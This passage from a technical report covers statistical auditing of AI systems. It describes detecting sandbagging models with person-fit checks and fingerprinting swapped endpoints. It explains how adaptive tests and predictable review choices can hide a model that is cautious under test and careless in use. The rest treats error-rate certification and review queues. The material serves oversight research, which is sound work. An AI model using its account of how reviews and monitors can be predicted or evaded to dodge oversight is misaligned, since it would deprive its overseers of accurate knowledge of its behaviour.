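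Two checks also produce more false alarms than one, so their combined false-positive rate is probably above 10%. Even at 10%, most flags may be false. If five of 100 systems sandbag selectively, person-fit would flag four or five of them along with nine or ten honest ones. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely, which takes reviewers' time.

Comparison with the past will also trigger the same alarm when a developer has really made a model more cautious. And if the model was already sandbagging when the tester made the older estimate, there is no change to find.

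The main limit is that these models were following an instruction, so the detection rates are best read as results for naive sandbagging. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that models that scheme and vary their answers more cleverly may be harder to catch, and that the experiments do not show whether the checks would work on a model trained to evade them.

### Fingerprints of a swapped model

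An auditor may also want to know whether a company is still serving the model that was tested. Many companies provide models through an endpoint, an internet address that accepts prompts and returns responses. The company can replace the model behind the endpoint without changing the name, for example with a compressed version that is cheaper to run.

Differences in ability are enough to detect most swaps of one model for another. Among the 8,911 possible pairs of 134 models, a 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of them by ability on at least one benchmark. Of the remaining 41 pairs, 24 were from a single developer. Models of equal ability can still pass different items, and these 41 pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items across the eight benchmarks. No pair in the whole group disagreed on fewer than 284 items.

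A response fingerprint uses these disagreements. The auditor saves each model's results on a chosen set of items, later gives the same items to the endpoint, and looks for the saved model whose results agree most with the endpoint's. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 16 endpoints with 500 items each and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Results for two catalogue entries differed on 8.0–9.4% of items, less than either entry's results differed when it was tested again (10.0–10.2%), so the two names probably belonged to one model.

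A model does not reproduce its own results exactly, and the amount of variation depends heavily on the scoring. On Do-Not-Answer, which a classifier scores, repeat runs of the same endpoint typically gave different results on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, where a pass depends on whether a similarity score crosses a threshold, the figure was 25%. Inconsistency in human reviewers would likewise make a fingerprint harder to recognize, so an auditor has to measure ordinary variation with the same items and scoring used for the fingerprint.

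One endpoint's results on TruthfulQA differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items, whereas resampling alone would have produced a difference of 2.0%. The cause could be new weights, different software or a different system prompt. A fingerprint can't show which, because it tests only whether behaviour has stayed the same.

### Why adaptive selection hides the evidence

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the person-fit audits on fixed sets of requests with a wide range of difficulties. An adaptive test would have narrowed that range and removed most of the evidence.

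Consider two items with the same discrimination a. The chance of passing the easy one and failing the hard one, divided by the chance of the reverse, is

exp(a × (difficulty of the hard item − difficulty of the easy item)).

For the items of difficulty −3 and 3 in the earlier example, this ratio is exp(6), or about 400. An adaptive test picks items close to the current ability estimate, so their difficulties might differ by only 0.4, which gives a ratio of about 1.5. When every item has a pass chance of exactly one half, every pattern of n answers has the same probability, 0.5 to the power n, so l − E and V are both zero and l_z is undefined.

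The test can go badly wrong without any warning. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in a quarter of the prompts, scattered at random, and a language model passes all of those but behaves normally on the rest. All items have a discrimination of 1. The adaptive test settles at the difficulty where the language model passes half of the items overall. If p is its pass rate on the ordinary prompts, then

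1/4 + 3/4 × p = 1/2,

so p is one third. A pass rate of one third means that the items are 0.69 harder than the language model's true ability. The test therefore overstates its ability by 0.69, while the passes and fails look just as they should.

Ten items 3 units harder than the estimate would usually expose the problem. An honest language model would pass about 0.5 of them on average, and this one would pass about 2.7, mostly because of the trigger. An auditor who flags any model that passes two or more would catch this one 79% of the time and wrongly flag an honest one 8% of the time. Ten items 3 units easier than the estimate would hardly help, because an honest model would pass 9.5 of them on average and this one would pass 9.3.

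Detecting the opposite case, a model that fails on purpose to hide a skill, requires very easy items. If the model deliberately fails a quarter of the items, the adaptive test understates its ability by 0.69, and the model passes about 7.3 of the ten very easy items instead of the predicted 9.5. An auditor who doesn't know which way a model might distort its results needs items at both ends of the scale.

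Very easy and very hard items reduce precision, because an item 3 units from the estimate gives only 0.05 units of information, compared with 0.25 for a well-matched one. Forty well-matched items give a standard error of 0.32. Replacing 20 of them with ten very easy and ten very hard items raises it to 0.41. An auditor could instead keep all 40 and add the 20 extreme items, which would require 20 more verdicts. Both options need a bank that contains extreme items, and efficient benchmarks such as ATLAS may have discarded the easiest ones.

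An odd pattern of results is not enough to identify its cause. A system that passes very hard items may have been sandbagging, or the items may have leaked into its training data.

### What psychometricians found

Bergstrom (1990), in *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, made the same argument about items with a 50% chance of success and proposed comparing the percentage of correct answers with the percentage expected from the items' average difficulty instead. For example, if the items were on average 0.4 easier than the test-taker's estimated ability, about 60% of the answers should be right. This comparison can reveal some inconsistent test-takers, but it would not catch the language model with the trigger phrase, because that model passes 50% of its items, as predicted.

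Later researchers mostly agree that detection is harder in adaptive tests. Dünya (2024), in *Adapting the Person Fit Analysis*, attributes the lower power of the usual statistics to the short length of adaptive tests and their narrow spread of difficulties. Walker and Engelhard (2016), in *Using Person Fit and Person Response Functions*, describe mixed results even for statistics designed for adaptive testing.

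Walker and Engelhard's simulation shows how a few off-target items help reveal misfit. Each 40-item test began with items of difficulty around −2, 0 and 2, whatever the test-taker's ability, and then became adaptive. One of the response patterns that the statistics flagged included an unexpected wrong answer to the opening item of difficulty −2. All the simulated test-takers followed the Rasch model, so this was a chance slip, and the example does not measure how often the method would catch real misbehaviour.

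Another approach uses the order of the answers. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the differences between results and predictions, x − P, and resets to zero whenever the total would go negative. A second sum tracks negative runs in the same way. If either passes a limit, the tester investigates. The method works even when every P is one half, because each pass adds 0.5, so ten passes in a row bring the total to at least 5. *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (van Krimpen-Stoop, 2001) found that CUSUM methods detected misfit better than other statistics in simulated adaptive tests. *Person fit based on statistical process control in an adaptive testing environment* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 1998) found that detection depended on the type of unusual behaviour.

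CUSUM is good at finding an abrupt change partway through a test, such as a person losing concentration. Dünya notes that memorised items may need other methods. The same probably applies to triggers scattered through a test, because they produce few long runs.

An auditor who suspects a particular category can group the answers by category instead. Suppose the ten special prompts in a 40-item adaptive test are all about weapons, and the language model passes all ten when it was predicted to pass five. An honest model would do that about once in 1,024 tests. The auditor can therefore detect targeted caution even in an adaptive test, if they pick the right grouping and the test includes enough items from that category. If the model responds to a trigger phrase the auditor doesn't know, the auditor can't group the answers this way.

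Graded marks may preserve more evidence than passes and fails. A mark from 0 to 4 has several steps of different difficulty, so one item covers a wider range of ability. In *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2000), a version of l_z for graded items stayed close to the standard normal distribution even in adaptive tests, which makes it easier to choose a cutoff. That result concerns false alarms among normal test-takers and doesn't show how well the statistic detects abnormal ones.

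### Why review needs some randomness

All these checks use answers that an AI model gave under test. If the AI model has always been cautious in tests and careless in use, its answers may fit the statistical model, match its history and agree with its fingerprint. People have to examine live outputs to find the difference, so it matters whether anyone can predict which outputs they will choose.

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party obeys the rules, as in arms control or tax audits. In *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the inspected party can manipulate data to conceal violations, so the inspector can't treat the data as ordinary measurements with random errors. In *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector aims to deter violations and, if one happens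 anyway, to detect it as early and with as high a probability as possible.

A small example shows why predictability defeats deterrence. Suppose a violation is worth g to the violator if nobody finds it and costs c if somebody does. If the inspector checks with probability p, a violation brings on average

(1 − p)g − pc.

This is negative when p is greater than g / (g + c). If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from the violation, any inspection rate above 10% makes violations unprofitable. An inspector who can visit 11% of sites can therefore make violations unprofitable at every site by choosing which to visit at random. If the inspector always visits the same 11%, violations are unprofitable only at those sites, because p is zero at the rest.

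Many efficient review rules are predictable. If a rule picks the item with the most Fisher information, anyone who has the item values and the answers so far can work out the next item. Some rules send people the outputs that an AI judge scores lowest, and anyone who can run the same judge can predict those choices.

A developer, a user or the AI system itself might take advantage of reviewers' predictable choices. AI systems may or may not weigh risks as the formula assumes, but training could have a similar effect without any calculation. If a developer retrains a model on reviewers' verdicts, the faults reviewers find should become rarer, but faults in outputs nobody reviews may remain.

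The review policy does not have to be secret. Avenhaus and colleagues show that an inspector can take the lead by announcing a strategy and committing to it. An organisation can therefore publish the share of outputs it reviews at random, as long as nobody can predict which outputs will be picked.

The timing of reviews also matters. Von Stengel solved a game in which someone might break the rules over several stages, for example by stealing nuclear material a little at a time. The best strategies are random, and the inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to one, but only "as long as inspections remain". A team that has used up its weekly random reviews by Thursday has no deterrent on Friday. It could avoid this by giving each output the same small chance of review when it arrives, but its workload would then vary from week to week.

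### Eighty targeted reviews and twenty random ones

Suppose a team can review 100 of the 10,000 outputs that a system produces each week. It spends 80 reviews on the outputs that look most suspicious and draws the other 20 at random from the remaining 9,920. If 500 of those contain violations, the chance of drawing at least one is about

1 − (1 − 500/9,920)²⁰ = 0.64.

If there is only one violation, the chance is 20/9,920, or 0.2%. The table shows how these chances change with how many of the 100 reviews are random.

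| Violations outside the targeted set | 20 random | 50 random | 100 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 50 | 10% | 22% | 40% |
| 100 | 18% | 40% | 64% |
| 500 | 64% | 92% | 99% |

The figures assume that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only half, the 64% falls to 40%.

Random review is useful for catching frequent violations but does little about rare ones. If the system commits 500 hidden violations a week, 20 random reviews a week have a 96% chance of including at least one within three weeks. If it commits one a week, the chance of finding any in a year is about 10%.

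Random reviews also do little to deter a single violation. With a 0.2% chance of review, the penalty for being caught would have to be about 500 times the gain from the violation. Making all 100 reviews random would raise the chance only to 1%, and the team would lose the targeted reviews, which may be finding most of the known kinds of fault. A 50% chance of finding a single violation would take about 5,000 random reviews a week. Where one violation could be a disaster, the team needs either a check on every output, such as an automatic screen, or a rule that a person must approve certain actions before the system carries them out.

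## Certifying an error rate with AI judges and selective human checks

Random reviews can also measure how often a system goes wrong. This needs no ability scale, item values or results from other systems. The result is a statement about the outputs themselves, such as "fewer than 1% of this month's answers are unsafe", which is what certification requires.

### What a clean random sample proves

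If 1% of a system's outputs are violations, the chance that n random outputs contain none is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. A team that reads 299 random outputs and finds no violations can therefore state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. The number of outputs needed is roughly three divided by the limit the team wants to certify. A limit of 0.5% takes 598 outputs with no violations, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995.

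Good systems often fail this test. About 0.19% of the Massachusetts essays had wrong scores, which is well under 0.5%, but a random sample of 598 would still include at least one wrong score, and so fail, 67% of the time. If the department read 1,000 essays, it could allow one wrong score with the same confidence, but the system would pass only 44% of the time. The department also can't simply retest after a failure, because at a true rate of 1%, a second attempt raises the chance of a false certificate from 5% to about 10%.

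The certificate covers only the outputs from which the team drew the sample. It also weights trivial and disastrous violations equally, and depends on the reviewers' verdicts being correct.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

Teams rarely want to review all outputs at the same rate. Suppose an AI judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and people review a random 10% of the flagged outputs and a random 1% of the others.

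| Group | Outputs | Reviewed | Errors found | Errors estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 20 / 0.10 = 200 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 90 | 1 | 1 / 0.01 = 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 190 | 21 | 300 |

Weighting each error by one divided by its chance of review gives an estimated error rate of 3% (300 / 10,000), while the raw rate among reviewed outputs is 11% (21 / 190). This works even if the judge's flags are inaccurate, as long as every output has a known chance of review above zero.

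Most of the uncertainty comes from the one error found among the unflagged outputs. If reviewers had found none there, the estimate would be 2%, and if they had found two, it would be 4%. The standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, slightly smaller than the 1.2 points for 190 reviews drawn at random from all the outputs. Those random reviews would also have found only about six errors, fewer than the weighted design found.

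### Adding the AI judge's verdicts

The weighted estimate uses the AI judge only to choose outputs. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, also uses its verdicts in the estimate:

estimate = judge's error rate on all outputs + (human error rate − judge's error rate on the same random sample).

Suppose the judge marks 8% of 10,000 outputs as wrong. People check a random 500 of them and find 20 errors (4%), while the judge had marked 43 of the same 500 (8.6%). The judge overstated the error rate in this sample by 4.6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 outputs is 8 − 4.6, or 3.4%. This correction worked best for unusually strong models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of benchmark methods. Here, an AI judge supplies the predictions.

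A biased judge doesn't bias the estimate but can make it less precise. If the judge caught 15 of the 20 errors, it missed five and raised 28 false alarms, so it disagreed with people on 33 outputs. The standard error is then 1.10 points, larger than the 0.85 points from the human checks alone. Later versions of PPI weight the judge's verdicts by how useful they are. Here the best weight is about a third, which gives an estimate of 3.8% and a standard error of 0.75 points.

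With the best weight and random selection, a judge can reduce the number of human checks by at most a fraction R², the squared correlation between its verdicts and people's. R² depends heavily on how common errors are. The table shows the largest possible reduction for two judges, one that correctly classifies 80% of faulty outputs and 80% of sound ones, and one that correctly classifies 95% of each.

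| Share of outputs with errors | Selection of outputs for people | 80% judge | 95% judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Random | 36% | 81% |
| 10% | Random | 17% | 61% |
| 1% | Random | 2% | 14% |
| Any | Half from flagged outputs, half from the rest | 36% | 81% |

When errors are rare, false alarms outnumber correct flags. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, the better judge flags 95 of the faulty outputs and 495 sound ones. Splitting the human checks evenly between flagged and unflagged outputs restores the saving, at least in large samples.

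In smaller samples, that last row is too optimistic. With a 1% error rate and 500 checks, people would read 250 outputs that the judge didn't flag. Only about one in 1,900 unflagged outputs is faulty, so they would usually find no errors, and a standard formula would then treat the unflagged group as almost error-free. But finding no errors in 250 outputs shows only that the group's error rate is below 1.2%. A team that needs a strict limit on rare errors still has to read hundreds or thousands of outputs that the judge passed.

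### Sending people the least certain verdicts

Many AI judges give a probability with each verdict, which allows finer selection than a flag does. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this with the PPI correction:

estimate = average over all outputs of [f + (Y − f) × ξ / π].

Here f is the judge's verdict, Y is the human verdict, π is the output's chance of human review, and ξ is 1 if a person reviews it and 0 if not. When π is the same for every output, this is ordinary PPI. The estimate is most precise when π is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error. For yes-or-no verdicts, Zrnic and Candès approximate this size with 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the judge's probability that the output is faulty. This equals 1 when p is one half and 0 when the judge is certain.

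Suppose a judge is confident about 9,000 outputs and wrong on 1% of them, and unsure about another 1,000 and wrong on 30% of those. The best way to allocate 500 human checks is to check about 19% of the unsure group and 3.5% of the confident group. The confident group still receives 311 checks because it is so much larger. The resulting estimate has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for PPI with random selection. PPI with random selection would need about 930 checks to match the lower standard error.

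If the judge is wrong on 5% of the outputs it is confident about, this advantage disappears, and both designs have a standard error of 1.2 points. The calculated interval widens to reflect the extra disagreements reviewers find, so it remains valid in large samples. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can produce very noisy estimates and wide intervals.

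An error distorts the estimate most when it is found in an output that had almost no chance of review. If that chance was 0.1%, the error counts as 1,000 outputs and moves an estimate for 10,000 outputs by 10 percentage points. Zrnic and Candès therefore spread part of the review budget evenly, regardless of the judge's confidence. If half of the 500 checks are assigned this way, every output has at least a 2.5% chance of review, and no single error can move the estimate by more than 0.4 points. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the same weakness by learning from data how to turn uncertainty scores into selection probabilities.

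Zrnic and Candès tested their method on opinion surveys, census data and protein research, and report that it can require over 80% fewer labels than classical methods. Those classical methods use no predictions, so the figure includes the benefit of both using predictions and choosing which items to label.

### A running total of evidence

Sometimes a team only has to decide whether a system's violation rate is acceptable. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a choice between two hypotheses, such as a rate of 10% or a rate of 20%. Its method, SCALE, extends the sequential probability ratio test, which adaptive exams also use for pass-or-fail decisions.

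The test keeps a running total. A violation is twice as likely at a rate of 20% as at 10%, so each one adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69. Each sound output adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.12. To keep the chance of either mistake at 1%, the test stops when the total reaches 4.6, which favours the 20% rate, or −4.6, which favours 10%. Seven violations or 40 sound outputs in a row would end it. If people judge every output, the test takes roughly 110 to 125 verdicts on average, while a test of fixed size needs about 260.

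An AI judge's verdicts can also add to the total. Ham and colleagues simulate a judge that correctly classifies 80% of violations and 80% of sound outputs. It would flag 26% of outputs at the lower violation rate and 32% at the higher one, so each flag adds only ln(0.32/0.26), or 0.21, to the total. The table gives the average evidence per verdict, measured as KL information.

| Source of the verdict | True rate 10% | True rate 20% |
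|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Person, with no AI verdict | 0.037 | 0.044 |
| Person, after the judge flags the output | 0.076 | 0.080 |
| Person, after the judge passes the output | 0.011 | 0.014 |

Having a human check an output the AI judge flagged adds about twice as much evidence as checking a random output, and at least five times as much as checking one the judge passed.

SCALE first collects a fixed pool of outputs. For each output, it can use a person alone, the AI judge alone, or the judge first and then a person if a human check would still add enough information. The probabilities of these choices depend on the costs and on which hypothesis the evidence so far favours. If the pool runs out before the total reaches a limit, SCALE decides with a fixed-size test, for which it reserves part of the permitted error. Ham and colleagues prove that SCALE's cost approaches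 the lowest any valid method could achieve as the error limits shrink towards zero.

The simulations counted one unit of cost for each output collected and one for each AI verdict. When a human verdict cost ten units, SCALE cost 1,093 units in total, compared with 1,718 for people alone and 2,021 for the AI judge alone, a saving of 36% over the cheaper source. The saving was about 20% when a human verdict cost five or 20 units, and there was none at two or 50, where one source was clearly cheaper than the other. Tightening both error limits from 1% to 0.01% raised the largest saving to 39%. At ten units per human verdict, the totals imply that SCALE used at most 68 human verdicts on average, about half as many as people alone needed.

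Safety limits are usually much stricter than 10%. People working alone would need about 2,900 verdicts on average to tell an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. The 80% judge would flag 20.3% of outputs at the lower rate and 20.6% at the higher, so a human verdict would provide more than 50 times as much evidence as an AI verdict. The judge could still help by directing people to flagged outputs, where a human verdict would provide nearly four times as much evidence as a human verdict on a random output.

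The error limits also apply only to the two stated rates. If the true rate is 15%, SCALE will choose one of them anyway.

### When the judge's error rates are uncertain

SCALE counts AI verdicts as evidence, so it needs an accurate estimate of how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge flags 25% of sound outputs instead of the assumed 20%. A system with a violation rate of 10% then has 30.5% of its outputs flagged, which is closer to the 32% expected at the higher rate than to the 26% expected at the lower one. A test that uses only AI verdicts will probably reach the wrong conclusion, and adding more of them will make that conclusion look better supported.

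Ham and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for a judge that people have checked many times on a stable population. Otherwise, they add a pilot in which people and the judge both label outputs until there are a minimum number of violations and a minimum number of sound outputs. The test then uses the error rates estimated from the pilot, with wider stopping limits and a larger evidence target to allow for inaccuracy in the estimates.

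A pilot can easily require more human verdicts than the test. At a violation rate of 10%, finding 50 violations takes about 500 human verdicts. The safety margins are also so cautious that, with the 10% and 20% hypotheses, the test falls back to human review of every output it uses under the paper's formulas unless the pilot includes more than 100,000 violations and as many sound outputs. The proof that the pilot adds negligible human review applies only as the error limits approach zero, and the reported savings come from simulations in which the judge's error rates were known. A team with a new AI judge should therefore not expect to save 36%.

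### How many human checks to plan

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats the planning as a two-stage study. An AI judge rates all N outputs, and people rate a random subset. The estimator has the same form as in active inference, so a poor judge reduces precision without introducing bias. If a study without the judge would need n* human ratings, the number needed with it is

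n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

If a study would need 200 human ratings without an AI judge (n* = 200), and the judge's ratings explain 70% of the variance in human ratings (R² = 0.7), then with 2,000 AI ratings people need to rate 65 outputs. More AI ratings can't reduce that number below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. When R² is only 0.1 and n* = 100, doubling the AI ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92.

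A judge may predict people's ratings well on one kind of output and badly on another. Kim gives an example with 500 outputs of each kind, R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, and n* = 200. The design that needs the fewest human ratings uses 33 for the first kind and 61 for the second, or 94 in total. A poorly chosen division needs 195, but reviewing both kinds at the same rate needs only about 102, so most of the reduction from 195 to 94 comes from avoiding a bad division. Across Kim's examples, uneven review rates saved at most 12.9% compared with equal ones.

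The plan depends on an R² value from earlier data. If a team expects 0.7 and the real value is 0.5, its 65 human ratings will be worth about 126 instead of 200. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of human labels needed to measure how well a judge agrees with people. The method draws 20 random subsets and chooses the one on which the judge's agreement with other AI models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. People then label that subset. Over 15 datasets, this reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with a random subset, and needed 32.5% fewer human labels. The method does not guarantee an unbiased estimate, so it suits planning better than certification.

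Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about AI judges. In their method, people's verdicts serve only to measure the judge's errors. If the judge accepts a share s of correct answers and a share α of wrong ones, and accepts a share q overall, then the system's accuracy is

θ = (q − α) / (s − α).

If a judge with s = 0.9 and α = 0.3 accepts 76% of answers, the implied accuracy is (0.76 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.46 / 0.6, or 77%. Dividing by s − α magnifies errors in the estimates when s and α are close.

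Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Even under ideal assumptions, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of the 56 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, no judge reduced it. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging a small Llama model, saved about 31% of the labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a plain random audit. A judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate, because GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time.

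These results are consistent with Kim's because the two methods use human verdicts differently. For the 80% judge and a system with a 10% error rate, Choi and colleagues' formula requires five times as many human labels as a random audit, while Kim's requires up to 17% fewer than the audit. Kim's method estimates the error rate from the human verdicts and uses the judge to make the estimate more precise, so a weak judge does little harm. Choi and colleagues' method makes sense mainly when a team already has a large set of labels from earlier work and good reason to think the judge's error rates haven't changed.

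Choi and colleagues also tested a design with no judge. They divided GPT-5.5's answers into bands by its stated confidence, then simulated people checking a random sample from each band. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.56 points when every band received the same number of checks and 2.46 when larger bands received more. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so giving larger bands more checks reduced the error about as much as adding 50 checks to a plain random sample would. It helped even though the models' confidence was often badly wrong. On MMMU-Pro, one model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by almost 60 points.

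### How this differs from item response theory

| | IRT and adaptive testing | Direct estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Ability on a scale that allows comparison across different items | Share of a defined set of outputs that are faulty |
| Main assumptions | Responses follow the fitted curve, and item values still hold | The team knows each output's chance of review |
| Effect of a poor model or AI judge | The estimate can be wrong while its standard error looks small | The interval becomes wider |
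| Data needed in advance | Verdicts on many earlier systems | None for a random sample |
| Outputs that occur only once | Need a substitute for earlier responses | No special difficulty |

SCALE and Choi and colleagues' method belong partly in the left column because both depend on a model of the judge's errors. For random review, weighting and PPI, the guarantee comes from random selection. A clean random sample has an exact guarantee at any size. The usual PPI intervals are approximate and need enough human checks to include some of the judge's mistakes.

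Direct estimation provides less information about the system than IRT does. A 3% error rate, like any percentage score, depends on how hard the month's prompts were. IRT can adjust for their difficulty when its assumptions hold.

### Using an IRT model to choose the checks

A team can use IRT's predictions without making its guarantee depend on them. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) does this with a method called Factorized Active Querying (FAQ). FAQ predicts answers with a statistical model much like an IRT model with several traits. After each answer, it updates its ability estimates and draws the next question at random, at first favouring questions that should reveal the abilities quickly, then increasingly those with a pass chance near one half. The recommended settings spread 5% of the selection probability evenly over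 all the questions.

FAQ then corrects its predictions by the same method as active inference. Unlike a purely adaptive test, it still includes some easy questions, and each unexpected failure on one counts heavily in the estimate. Outdated item values therefore reduce precision but do not bias the result.

Wu and colleagues fitted FAQ to results from about 2,200 older language models and tested it on about 2,200 newer ones. With a complete history, FAQ needed only a fifth to a quarter as many questions as random selection to reach the same precision. Its 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, and this rate did not systematically decline for newer models. When only 0.1% of the history was available, FAQ's advantage over the best simpler method was small. Wu and colleagues expect no gain over random selection when there is no history or other useful information.

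FAQ also did well with only 12% of one history, but that 12% still contained about 2.5 million computer-scored verdicts, far more than a human review team could supply.

For live outputs, which have no history, several AI judges could score each output. A many-facet Rasch model would separate real disagreement about an output from differences in the judges' severity, and people could review the disputed outputs more often. This may help only modestly, because Cong and colleagues found that most of the judgements AI judges find hard are not hard for people. But if every output has a known chance of human review, predicting poorly which verdicts are uncertain wastes some reviews without invalidating the estimated error rate.

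## Review queues: finding the errors that matter most

A team that has certified an error rate below 1% still doesn't know which outputs are wrong. If it wants to stop bad outputs before they reach users, it needs a review queue, which sets the order in which people check outputs until the review budget runs out. The outputs that reveal most about the system often shouldn't come first in this queue.

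### Uncertainty and expected loss

A medical chatbot might give one answer with an even chance of a formatting mistake and another with a small chance of the wrong drug dose. The loss from either error can be measured in any unit, such as dollars or hours of repair work.

| Answer | Chance of error (p) | Loss if wrong | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
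| Drug dose | 2% | 100 | 0.02 | 2 |

An adaptive test would prefer the formatting answer because its result is less certain. But the dose answer has four times the expected loss.

Expected loss is still only an upper limit on the loss a check can prevent. Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected loss of the best choice without it minus the expected loss of the best choices with it. They have quantified this value since at least 1959, according to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*.

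Suppose the team can either release the dose answer or withhold it, and withholding a correct answer also does harm. The reviewer may be perfect, or may be fallible, catching half of the wrong doses and rejecting 5% of the right ones.

| Cost of withholding a sound answer | Best choice without review | Expected loss | Value of a perfect review | Value of a fallible review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Release | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.76 |
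| 1 | Withhold | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

In the second row, the fallible review has no value because the team would withhold the answer whatever the verdict. Even after the reviewer approves the answer, a 1.06% chance of a wrong dose remains, so releasing it has an expected loss of 1.06, compared with 0.99 for withholding it.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) looked for the same effect in the readings of five radiologists who each judged 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. An AI model estimated the chance of disease, and the researchers calculated whether a radiologist's opinion would change the best decision. If missing a disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to treat when the chance of disease is above 1/6, and the threshold rises to 5/6 if a false alarm is five times as bad as a missed disease.

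With the 5/6 threshold, the radiologists' opinions almost never affected the decision. Among the tenth of cases in which radiologist and AI disagreed most, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated effect in 97.4%, compared with 28.3% with the 1/6 threshold. If an opinion raises the estimated chance of disease from 5% to 40%, the estimate crosses the 1/6 threshold but not the 5/6 threshold.

Shah and colleagues then simulated a budget that let radiologists review 20% of cases. The table shows the average gain per case over no review. A correct decision earns one point, but in the last column, correctly detecting a disease earns five.

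| How the program chose cases | All errors cost the same | Misses cost five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of the radiologist's opinion | 0.164 | 0.191 |
| Closeness to the treatment threshold | 0.144 | 0.189 |
| The AI model's uncertainty | 0.144 | 0.149 |
| Random | 0.076 | 0.109 |

When misses counted more than false alarms, choosing the cases closest to the threshold worked almost as well as the full calculation, although it used no information about the radiologists. A team that knows only how harmful each type of error is can therefore get most of the benefit. However, the study used existing readings and treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the true diagnosis.

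### A score for review value

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a score for ordering AI answers about documents:

review value = (risk × ease of correction × impact) / cost.

Risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong. Ease of correction is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how clearly the available evidence identifies what needs fixing and one for how obvious the fix is. Impact is the severity of the error, and cost is the effort of reviewing the answer.

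A wrong number is easy to correct if the source table contains the right one, so its ease is 1. A distortion of scope, in which an answer stretches a finding beyond the cases it covers, has an ease of only 0.09. A suspected distortion of scope with a 90% risk and an impact of 2 scores 0.9 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.16. A suspected wrong number with a 50% risk and an impact of 1 scores 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.50, so it goes first in the queue.

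To test the score, Park and colleagues built 720 answers from 120 facts in two public datasets, one of financial reports and one of scientific claims. They made half the answers wrong by introducing errors of known types, and wrote the other half in a matching style so that the wording would not reveal the errors. A budget of 20% allowed reviewers to check 144 answers.

One main measure, the wrong-answer exposure ratio, is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews. With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, it can't fall below 216/360, or 0.600. The other, post-repair residual exposure, also counts a reviewed wrong answer as exposed unless a fixed rule can correct it from the benchmark's data.

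| Queue order | Wrong answers unreviewed | Still exposed after repair | Errors corrected | Unreviewed share, weighted by impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 0.605 | 0.881 | 43 | 0.549 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 | 102 | 0.668 |

Nearly every review in both queues went to a wrong answer, so better error detection could hardly have helped. The review-value queue led to more than twice as many corrections because it prioritized errors that the rules could fix. Random review would have corrected about 32 errors, only slightly fewer than the risk-only queue, even though the risk-only queue found about twice as many wrong answers as random review would have.

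### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The last column of that table shows that, measured by impact, the review-value queue left more harm unreviewed than the risk-only queue did. A breakdown of one run by type of error shows why.

| Type of error | Ease | Impact | Ease × impact | Left unreviewed | Correctable by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 7% | 60 of 60 |
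| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% | 60 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78% | 32 of 60 |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 63% | 0 of 120 |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% | 0 of 60 |

Reviewers would have seen almost all of the wrong numbers and none of the distortions of scope. In this table, ease varies elevenfold and impact only threefold, so ease mostly determines the order. If some errors were 100 times as harmful as others, as in the drug example, the same formula could rank those errors first even if they were hard to correct.

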